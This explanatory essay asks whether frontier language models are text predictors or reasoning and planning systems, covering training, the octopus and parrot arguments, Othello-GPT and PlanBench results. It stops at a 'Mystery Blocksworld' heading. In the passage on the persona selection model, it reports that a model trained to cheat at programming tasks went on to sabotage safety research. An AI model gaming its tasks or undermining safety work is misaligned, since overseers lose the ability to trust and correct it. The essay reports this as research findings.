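# Are Frontier AI Systems Chatbots or Reasoning and Planning Systems?

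## What the two descriptions claim

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It produces output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Most people use them through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where they type a message and get a reply.

The older description is that these systems are text predictors, programs that guess the next word from patterns in what people have written. Slogans for this view include "autocomplete on steroids" and "stochastic parrots", which comes from a 2021 paper. Kambhampati (2024) preferred "n-gram models on steroids" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* N-gram models are much simpler programs that predict each word from the few words before it. The newer description is that the strongest models are general systems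 that reason through problems and plan towards goals. A commentator in Big Think argues heatedly that the parrot view is out of date and gives the public a false sense of security.

The two sides agree about most of the engineering, so that is the place to begin.

### From text predictor to product

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In an example from *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the text so far ends with "process of knowledge" and the model continues with "acquisition, justification, and understanding". This takes six predictions, one for each word and comma.

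The ability to do this comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. Melanie Mitchell, an AI and cognitive science researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, explains it in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) with the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". A good model gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. Since the training text already contains the right word, a separate program can compare it with the prediction and adjust the network's parameters, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. The usual penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over an enormous body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in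 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

This procedure does not specify what the network must compute internally to make the penalty small, and much of the dispute starts there. Mitchell recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network which learns to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world that the text describes. Mitchell doubts that any such model resembles a person's.

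A network fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. To make it answer, developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, and they ask human raters which of several responses they prefer and use those preferences as a reward. In mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, they can reward correct answers directly. Developers have used this method to make reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (the intermediate text on the way to an answer) before they reply.

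Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training alters the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter over them. So the finished model still returns a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities now lean towards whatever earned reward and no longer estimate how a text from the internet would continue. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes the form of the output but covers only part of the training.

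A model is also different from the things people build with it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urged readers to think about the two separately, and Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) explains the construction step by step. The bare model is a function from tokens to probabilities, and it does nothing until a program calls it. A loop that keeps drawing tokens from the model produces a whole reply. An outer loop that alternates between the user's messages and these replies produces a chatbot. An agent needs one more loop, in which software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as running a search or some code, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, which then chooses again. Lin points out that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though every call to the model is still a next-token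 prediction.

The same model can therefore sit inside a chat assistant, a coding tool and an agent. The newsletter Interconnects wrote in 2025 that the original chatbots were little more than a set of parameters with light software around them, whereas current reasoning models also search for information and act through tools. People still use many of these models through a chat window, and the word "chatbot" describes that interface rather than what the model can do.

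### What would count as reasoning

Reasoning needs a definition that a system could fail to meet, or the dispute is only about words. A workable definition is that a system reasons when it reaches an answer through intermediate steps, each drawing on the problem or on earlier steps, and the answer depends on those steps. The steps may appear as text or stay inside the network. The answer should change accordingly when someone changes a premise that matters, but not when someone changes a name that makes no logical difference.

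A correct answer does not by itself show that a system reasoned. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates reasoning from memorisation, which it defines as reproducing a previously observed sequence almost token for token. Memorisation usually works only when the wording changes little. An exam question that asks for the name of a logical fallacy may test only memorisation. Kambhampati describes a looser kind of recall, "approximate retrieval", in which a model reconstructs a plausible completion word by word from the large amount of similar text it was trained on. The wording of the output may be new even when the answer succeeds because it resembles that text.

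The line between retrieval and reasoning may not be sharp. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) treats the two as ends of a spectrum that a single next-token predictor can cover, by composing exact steps where a task has clear structure and falling back on statistical patterns where the next step is ambiguous. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) considers the possibility that people's everyday reasoning is also pattern matching, so that their answers depend on what they know about the particular things in a problem as well as on its abstract form. If so, showing that a model matches patterns does not show that it fails to reason. It is more useful to measure how far the ability carries over to unfamiliar material.

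### Planning: a package from Paris to London

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions because it is expected to lead from the present state to a goal. Computer scientists have a stricter vocabulary for planning than for reasoning. In a small example that follows the rules of *Planning with Blackbox*, a student exercise from Eastern Michigan University, a truck must take a package from Paris to London. In the initial state, the truck is empty, and both it and the package are in Paris. The goal is for the package to be in London. Three actions are available.

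| Action | Possible only if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | truck and package are in the same city, and the truck is empty | the package is in the truck, which is no longer empty |
| Drive to another city | the truck is in the city of departure | the truck is in the other city |
| Unload the package | the package is in the truck | the package is in the truck's current city, and the truck is empty |

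To move a package from Paris to London, a valid plan is to load it in Paris, drive to London and unload it. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action is applicable if the state satisfies its preconditions. In the simplest case, it turns state *S* into (*S* \ *D*) ∪ *A*, where *D* is the set of facts it makes false and *A* is the set it makes true. A plan is valid if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. A short program can check this without anyone having to judge whether the plan sounds sensible.

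If the truck starts in London instead, "load, drive, unload" fails at the first step because the package is in Paris. A valid plan must begin by driving there. A system that had learned from thousands of delivery stories might give the three-step plan in both cases. In the original case that plan would be valid, but the system would have produced it without planning.

This is why a tester changes the task. The tester can move the truck, add packages or produce an obfuscated task, in which nonsense words replace "truck", "load" and the rest so that only the formal structure is left. Obfuscation is one way to follow Kambhampati's recommendation to make approximate retrieval less effective and see what remains. It makes no difference to a classical planner, a conventional search program that works on the formal description alone. Adding packages does affect a planner, because it increases the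 number of possible states. There are six states with two cities and one package, and 1.5 million with ten cities and five packages if the truck has room for one package.

### Four claims in one

Calling a model a reasoning and planning system can involve up to four claims: that it solves new multi-step problems, that it finds sequences of actions that reach a goal, that it internally represents later outputs and these representations shape earlier outputs, and that it pursues a goal over long tasks by acting. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a system without the others. For example, a classical planner finds sequences of actions but cannot solve a word problem.

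The claim about new problems would be weaker if a model's success depended more on how familiar a problem is than on how hard it is. For example, a model might solve a hard problem that has circulated online but fail an easier one that has not, or make a mistake when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. A single failure is weak evidence because people make mistakes too, and so is a single success if the problem or a very similar one was in the training data.

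Planning, in the sense of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, is narrower than reasoning and easier to score. The claim that a model can plan would be weakened if, on problems a classical planner can solve, its plans broke a precondition or stopped short of the goal increasingly often as the plans grew longer or as meaningful names were replaced with arbitrary ones. However, a model may translate the problem into formal notation and pass it to a classical planner. A valid plan is then good evidence that the combined system can plan, but weak evidence that the network can plan alone.

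Behaviour cannot settle the claim of latent planning, which is about a model's internal representations. A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet may go word by word and find a rhyme only at the last word, or it may choose the rhyme early and build the line towards it. Both processes could produce the same line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that ordinary behavioural tests may therefore underestimate how much models plan.

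Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, offer a test that a model can fail. They look for an internal feature whose projection onto the model's vocabulary ranks a later token among the top candidates. Then they suppress the feature early and let the model continue. They count the model as planning only if the suppression changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later token from the output. If the feature matters only at the position just before the later token, they call it improvisation. Finding only improvisation in a model would count against the claim, though not conclusively, because they do not present their definitions as exhaustive. They also set aside ambiguous cases, such as a later token that already appears in the prompt.

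*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) argues that training on the next token does not rule out such foresight, citing a theoretical equivalence between predicting next tokens and modelling whole sequences. The intuition is that the probability of a next token is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it. For instance, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet produced. But this describes what an ideal predictor would take into account. Experiments like those of Nainani and colleagues are needed to test whether a particular network contains a separate representation of the later word.

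Pursuing a goal over a long task requires an agent, because a model on its own cannot act. Researchers can express this ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The claim would be weaker if agents dropped the goal after a setback, repeated an action that had already failed, or finished only when a person redirected them. It would also be weaker if hand-written software supplied the sequence of steps and the model only filled in the words. Success on a long task would not prove that a system plans, since a robot vacuum cleaner can clean a room without a plan by turning whenever it hits a wall.

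### What "best understood as" can mean

Even with complete evidence on all four claims, people could disagree about what frontier models are "best understood as", because the phrase mixes several standards.

One test of a description is whether it helps people predict what the system will do, whatever is going on inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as though it had beliefs and aims in order to make sense of its behaviour. Shanahan finds this natural in casual talk, because it is easier to say that ChatGPT thinks someone wrote a certain paper than to describe which strings its parameters make likely.

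A different standard is whether a description matches the system's mechanism. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes part of the mechanism, and Lin objects only when people treat it as a complete account. Whether "planner" is also accurate depends on what the network computes between input and output.

A description can also be judged by the decisions it leads to. Mitchell observes that people who see AI as a new tool will tend to regulate its uses as they regulate medical devices or cars, while people who see an agent that may "go rogue" will favor stronger measures, such as limits on the computing power developers may use for training. She is sympathetic to scholars who would stop describing language models as individual minds and instead class them with writing, libraries and markets, as technologies for passing on what other people know. The commentator in Big Think fears the opposite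 mistake, that the public will take comfort in the description of AI as a parrot.

These standards can give different answers about one system. Suppose a freight company runs an agent that books trucks and reliably gets packages from Paris to London. A dispatcher can best predict its next booking by treating it as a planner and asking what would bring the package closer to London. A researcher who examines the network might find stored templates for common routes and nothing like a search through possible states. A manager deciding whether to give the agent a payment card needs to know which tools it can use, what it can spend and how often it fails. The manager can't learn this from the labels "planner" or "text predictor", and "chatbot" would be the most misleading of the three if it suggested that the system only talks.

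The two labels are compatible, since a chatbot can contain a reasoning system. A chatbot asked for a delivery schedule may run several searches and some code, and produce pages of intermediate working, before it gives a two-line reply. It generates every token of this by next-token prediction. Shanahan remarked in a 2022 paper that all a bare model does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction, and some readers took this to mean that chatbots are just predictors and so cannot have beliefs. Shanahan has since rejected that reading, and would now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, where he once wrote "reduced to".

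Reasoning and planning in the sense of the four claims do not imply consciousness. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, treats consciousness as a separate question, with its own evidence on each side, and considers both pure language models and extended models that can run code or query databases. Nor do the claims imply human-like thought. Interconnects notes that the "thoughts" of a reasoning model take a very different form from the human thoughts that inspired the name, and Lin would reserve words such as "belief" and "intention" for functional roles that the speaker has carefully specified. Planning programs are also much older than language models. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built one called STRIPS in 1971. A program of that kind can plan how to get the package to London, and no one supposes that it has an inner life.

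## 2020 to 2022: the case that language models only predict text

By 2020 language models were scoring well on reading comprehension tests, and some researchers and journalists wrote that the models understood what they read. Bender and Koller (2020) disagreed in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), arguing that a system trained only to predict text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets.

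Their argument depends on two definitions. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use it to convey. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is outside language. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. A body of text contains expressions but none of the intents behind them, so a learner that has only text lacks the *i* in every pair.

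### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

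The octopus can manage small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends something B used to write after similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails here because a useful answer has to connect the words to real sticks and bears. Bender and Koller gave much the same plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One of its continuations was advice to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store.

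The bear story tests ingenuity as well as understanding, so they add narrower cases. In one, a developer trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asks it to run a program. In another, the training data are English text and unlabelled photos, and the test question is how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair, but their point is that the unfairness comes from training data that lack the link between form and meaning.

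Bender and Koller also had experimental support. BERT, a Google language model, had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the examples so that particular words no longer predicted the answer. Children also seem to need more than listening to learn a language. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

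*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used the argument to warn about the harms of language models. Much of the paper is about the problems with ever larger models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage on why people take the output for meaningful text. Readers automatically form an idea of who wrote a text and what that person wanted to convey, so they supply some of the coherence they find. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability and without reference to meaning. Among its examples of harm is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Fluent text like this, which no person meant, can mislead readers whether or not the software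 can reason.

### Meaning, training and competence

The two papers combine a claim about meaning, a claim about training and a forecast about competence. Later evidence affects each of them differently.

The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning nearly follows from defining meaning as a link to something outside language. But that definition puts no clear limit on what a system can do. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate only from separate texts in two languages. They write that if such programs ever matched other translation software, the lesson might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender of the claim could say the same about mathematics or programming. No test result could then disprove the claim, so it would be of little use for predicting what a model can do.

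The claim about training covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller exempt models that later train on reading comprehension questions, because the answers carry information about how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also concede that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected output. A learner able to use those tests would have partial access to meaning. The human ratings and automatic checks used in post-training now supply much more of this kind of information, so the argument does not cover today's chatbots. The octopus thought experiment cannot settle how much meaning such training provides.

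The forecast about competence was the least accurate. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model, but GPT-3, also from 2020 and trained only to predict text, could already add two-digit numbers. In reply to the suggestion that enough text might solve the problem, they wrote that people always have new things to talk about, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This reply is weak because it assumes that a system without access to meaning can only memorise, when it might instead learn a procedure that also works on new cases.

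### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for such a procedure in the board game Othello, which is simple enough for them to know everything about it. Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves records only where the players put their discs, so anyone who wants to know the position must work it out.

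The researchers trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. It had 60 possible tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time on games outside its training data, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

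To test whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers trained a new copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new copy's error rate on games absent from its training data was 0.02%, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

Next they trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it runs. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, or roughly one square per board. No probe of the untrained network had an error rate below 25%. The trained network therefore contained information about the board. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also ran a causal experiment to test whether Othello-GPT used the board information.

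The researchers changed the activations until the probe's output indicated a different state for one chosen square, then let the network finish its calculation. If Othello-GPT used this internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered position. They counted as errors any illegal moves the network predicted and any legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They then tried 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, so the training data could not have shown the network which moves would be legal there. The average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

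Later research strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This explains why the simplest probes, which looked for black and white, had done badly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, with the right representation, a simple edit is enough to change the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

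*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The first step may be a large collection of local rules, whereas a person would learn one rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere. One of the network's rules is roughly "if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's". This rule applies to one corner of the board and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it.

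Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the state of the board when they learn new tasks. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on a few examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that uses the board should give all of them the same label. One of the networks, a transformer (the design behind GPT), scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect. The same design without any Othello training scored 0.71, so the training had not helped. When they trained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the resulting board still allowed the right set of legal moves, which suggests the network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict them.

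These results fit together if the internal board is real but specialised. The network computes the board and uses it, since the edits are hard to explain otherwise. But the board is for predicting legal moves and is not readily useful for anything else. None of this involves planning. The main version of Othello-GPT was trained on random moves, so its training did not reward good moves over bad ones. The network also had only about 25 million parameters, and a game with fixed rules is far simpler than the world that people write about.

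The experiment does count against part of the parrot argument. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Othello-GPT formed a model of the board even though its training data never included one, so the absence of something from the training data does not prove its absence from the network.

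Othello-GPT doesn't affect Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. The moves fully determine the board, so they could class the board as hidden structure in the form, like grammar, which they agree a system might learn from text. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which uses Othello-GPT as a case study, lists the convention that ties each token to a square among the principles connecting the model to the game. People supply that convention, and nothing in the network connects the token "C4" to a square on a physical board.

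### How "chatbot" became the public's word

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the Othello paper appeared. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a "model" that "interacts in a conversational way" and used the word "chatbot" only once, when describing the training. Journalists used the word more prominently. The Decoder put it in a headline, *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, and Roose (2022), in the New York Times article *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, called ChatGPT "the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public".

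ChatGPT had over a million users within days of its release. But according to the Columbia Journalism Review, online news coverage only picked up in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft added a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to Bing and Google announced its own chatbot. So the first news most readers saw about language models was about chatbots.

The word was natural for a program that people talk to, but it suggested something modest. Bender and Koller had used it for the octopus's small talk, the part of the conversation that requires no knowledge of the islands. On launch day, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman instead described language as an interface, probably the best way to work with computers until people can connect their brains to them.

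By then the system behind the chat window was no longer a pure text predictor. OpenAI had post-trained a GPT-3.5 model using both conversations in which human trainers played the user and the assistant, and the trainers' rankings of alternative replies. The announcement illustrates one effect of this training with a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. An earlier model, InstructGPT, answered that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

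In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that this is hard to fix because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Users still encountered the fault that the parrot paper had described, which was fluent text that nobody had checked. This helps to explain why the slogan remained in use even though the octopus argument no longer strictly applied to the most famous language model.

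### Is a post-trained model still a next-token predictor?

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce writing by making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word, not by thinking. The journalist Kelsey Piper responded in The Argument in 2026 with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. Piper installed a version of GPT-2 that had only been pretrained and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 treated the request as more text to continue. Claude, which has had post-training, instead wrote a bad poem that began with Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880. Piper concludes that almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from work done after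 pretraining.

The comparison shows that today's assistants are not raw text predictors. It does not show where their intelligence comes from, because GPT-2 is also a tiny model from 2019, as Piper acknowledges. A fair test would compare one large model before and after post-training. The parrot paper offers some evidence on this. It reproduces an exchange about a Russian mercenary group in which researchers gave the original GPT-3 the opening, and the model continued with fluent, relevant questions and answers. This suggests that a large enough raw model behaves a little like an assistant when given the right opening. Post-training makes that behaviour reliable and adds to it, but the raw model already has a lot of ability.

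A reader commenting on Piper's essay made much the same point but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader wrote that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that post-training only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all of the information was already in the raw model. The same reasoning also answers another of Piper's arguments, that a mere predictor of likely text could not write deliberately unlikely text on request, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it.

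The rejoinder is right about the form of the output, and largely right that much of the knowledge comes from pretraining. But the word "only" is misleading, because a modest shift in the probability of each token can turn something a model almost never does into something it does regularly. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each right token a probability of 0.5. The chance that it writes the whole answer is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If further training raises each probability to 0.9, the chance is about one in eight.

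More importantly, anything that produces text has a distribution over next tokens. A classical planner that prints "load, drive, unload" for the package from Paris gives each of those words a probability of 1, but it is still a planner. To find out whether a language model reasons or plans, researchers have to examine how it produces its probabilities, and the rejoinder does not address this.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to this case in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the critics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but a person working on a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander also draws a closer parallel from neuroscience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely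 by predicting its next sensory input, so if learning by prediction ruled out thought, it would rule out human thought too.

His example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally a next-token task. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one helix against another. A table of which token tends to follow which would not contain this kind of structure.

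Alexander is right that the training objective does not reveal the mechanism, and Othello-GPT is a clearer example than any he gives. He also suggests that an AI probably thinks with a model of the world, as a person does, because the best way to predict a tiger is to know about tigers. But his first point limits this conclusion, because a network can learn to predict orbits without learning the physics that produces them. Vafa and colleagues trained one on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

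So prediction can lead to a model of the world, as it partly did with Othello, or to a set of shortcuts, as it did with the orbits. The evolution analogy doesn't show which of these a given language model has. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internals, as the later studies of planning in poems did, or test it on problems where the shortcuts fail.

Piper also argues from what the systems do, and this argument doesn't depend on any view of their training. She asked Claude for a raw model to use in the essay, and it had GPT-2 running on her laptop within five minutes. In another window, Claude was modifying a video game, and when the game crashed, it found the screenshot of the error and fixed the fault. But for the reader who defended next-token prediction, Claude left subtle bugs in a programming project and saved little or no work. Two users' experiences can't settle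 how capable a model is, but unlike the phrase "next-token predictor", they are evidence of its capability.

### A library or a character

Two other descriptions avoid the choice between a parrot and a mind. Melanie Mitchell favours the first, which Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans set out in a 2025 article in Science, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. Print and libraries have long stored knowledge that no single person holds, and markets condense what millions of buyers and sellers know into prices. On this account, a language model does something similar by reorganising what people have written so that others can draw on it, and asking whether it is intelligent is a bit like asking whether a library is.

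The account explains why models know so much about so many subjects when no individual does. It also draws attention to whose knowledge goes into them, which matters however well a model reasons. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had raised this issue in 2021. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men.

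The cultural technology account is weaker, however, as an argument that models do not reason. Language models can solve some equations that do not appear in their training text, whereas a library holds only what is in its books. When a model learns by trying solutions that software then checks, some of what it learns comes from those trials rather than from human writing. A market is also a cultural technology, and it computes prices that no trader worked out. A language model could likewise be a cultural technology and still reason and plan.

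The other description is that the assistant is a character. *Role play with large language models*, published in Nature in 2023 by Murray Shanahan and two colleagues, develops this idea with examples that include the game of twenty questions. A chatbot may say "I've thought of an object" without having settled on one, as a person normally would have. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, and each will fit its earlier answers. The model is producing what a player would say, and players with different objects in mind could all have given the same answers so far.

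In 2026 Anthropic published a related account, which it calls the persona selection model. In pretraining, a network learns to imitate the many kinds of people and fictional characters that appear in text. Post-training then picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. The best argument for this account is that it explains why a model that Anthropic trained to cheat at programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. If training teaches a model what sort of character it is playing, the cheating would affect its other behaviour, because someone who cheats at work may well be untrustworthy elsewhere. The account also explains why the wider misbehaviour went away when the instructions asked for the cheating, since doing as asked isn't a sign of bad character.

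The character account is a good guide to a model's manners, apparent opinions and statements such as "I've thought of an object", but a poor guide to its abilities. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but when a model plays a mathematician and writes a correct proof, the proof is real. The parrot argument began with the question of whether the network recalls a similar proof or works through the steps. Answering that question requires tests that a model can't pass by recall alone.

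## 2022 to 2024: planning tests that language models failed

Formal planning problems, like the delivery from Paris to London, suit this purpose well because software can check the answers and generate new problems of any size. Early claims that language models could plan mostly rested on everyday requests, such as organising a wedding or tidying a kitchen. People judge such plans by whether they sound sensible, and tend to fill in missing steps without noticing. The model may also have read thousands of wedding plans.

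Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built the best-known tests of this kind, and for two years the results were some of the best evidence for the older description of language models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared newer models with competition-winning planners and found that the general conclusion that language models can't plan no longer holds.

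### Blocksworld

Most of the tests use Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research. Coloured blocks stand on a table, singly or in towers, and one hand moves them, holding only one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. The hand can take only clear blocks and can stack a block only on a clear one.

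Suppose yellow is on red, and red is on blue. The goal is to have red on yellow and yellow on blue. The shortest plan has eight steps.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from red | the hand holds yellow; red is on blue |
| 2 | Put down yellow | yellow is on the table; red is on blue |
| 3 | Unstack red from blue | the hand holds red; yellow and blue are on the table |
| 4 | Put down red | all three blocks are on the table |
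| 5 | Pick up yellow | the hand holds yellow |
| 6 | Stack yellow on blue | yellow is on blue; red is on the table |
| 7 | Pick up red | the hand holds red |
| 8 | Stack red on yellow | red is on yellow, and yellow is on blue |

At step 4, the hand is holding red, yellow is clear, and the goal requires red to be on yellow. Stacking red on yellow now would be legal and would achieve half of the goal, but red would then cover yellow, which still has to go on blue. To avoid this mistake, a planner has to consider how one part of the goal affects the other.

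*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a session in which GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, got a version of this problem with an orange block between red and blue. GPT-4's first plan began by unstacking red from orange, which is illegal because yellow was on top of red. The checking program reported that red was not clear. GPT-4 apologised, but its next five plans also contained illegal moves. Three of them put a block on yellow and then tried to pick yellow up. The seventh plan was legal but built the wrong tower.

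Adding blocks makes the problem harder, just as adding packages makes a delivery problem harder. When the hand is empty, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five blocks in 501 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million ways.

### PlanBench and the human baseline

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) turned Blocksworld and a delivery problem called Logistics into *PlanBench*, a benchmark for language models. A program generates random problems in formal notation, and templates translate them into English. The model receives the rules, one solved example and a new problem. Software then translates the model's answer back into formal actions, and a program called VAL checks whether they are legal and reach the goal.

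The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and their shortest solutions take 2 to 16 steps. GPT-3 solved 6 (1%), InstructGPT-3, a version with post-training, solved 41 (6.8%), and GPT-4 solved 206 (34.3%). In the first version of the companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues noted that neither GPT-3 nor InstructGPT-3 had solved any problem with five blocks.

For comparison, the researchers gave 50 people a practice problem and then one randomly chosen problem each, with a bonus for a valid plan. Thirty-nine people (78%) succeeded, and 35 of those found a shortest plan. The researchers call this baseline preliminary, and the sample is small, but the gap between 78% and GPT-4's 34% is too large to be due to chance. All 11 people who failed had included an illegal move, and GPT-4 often made the same mistake, so the evidence against GPT-4 was how often it failed on such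 small problems.

*PlanBench* also tests simpler skills, and some of those results suggest why the models failed at planning. In one test, GPT-4 received a starting position and a list of legal moves, and only had to describe the final position. It was right in 191 of 600 cases. A model that loses track of the blocks will have trouble telling which ones are clear. Another test repeated the solved example with its goals in a different order. GPT-4 could have copied the plan from the prompt, but it still failed 23% of the time.

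The usual ways of improving a model's performance helped little. Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4 a solved example that gave the position before and after every move, and asked it to answer in the same format. This raised its score from 206 to 214. They also trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, after which it solved 122 of the 600. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind got somewhat better results. In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, they agreed that planning was still difficult for language models, but found that putting many solved examples in the prompt helped, as did further training on the best plans.

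### Mystery Blocksworld

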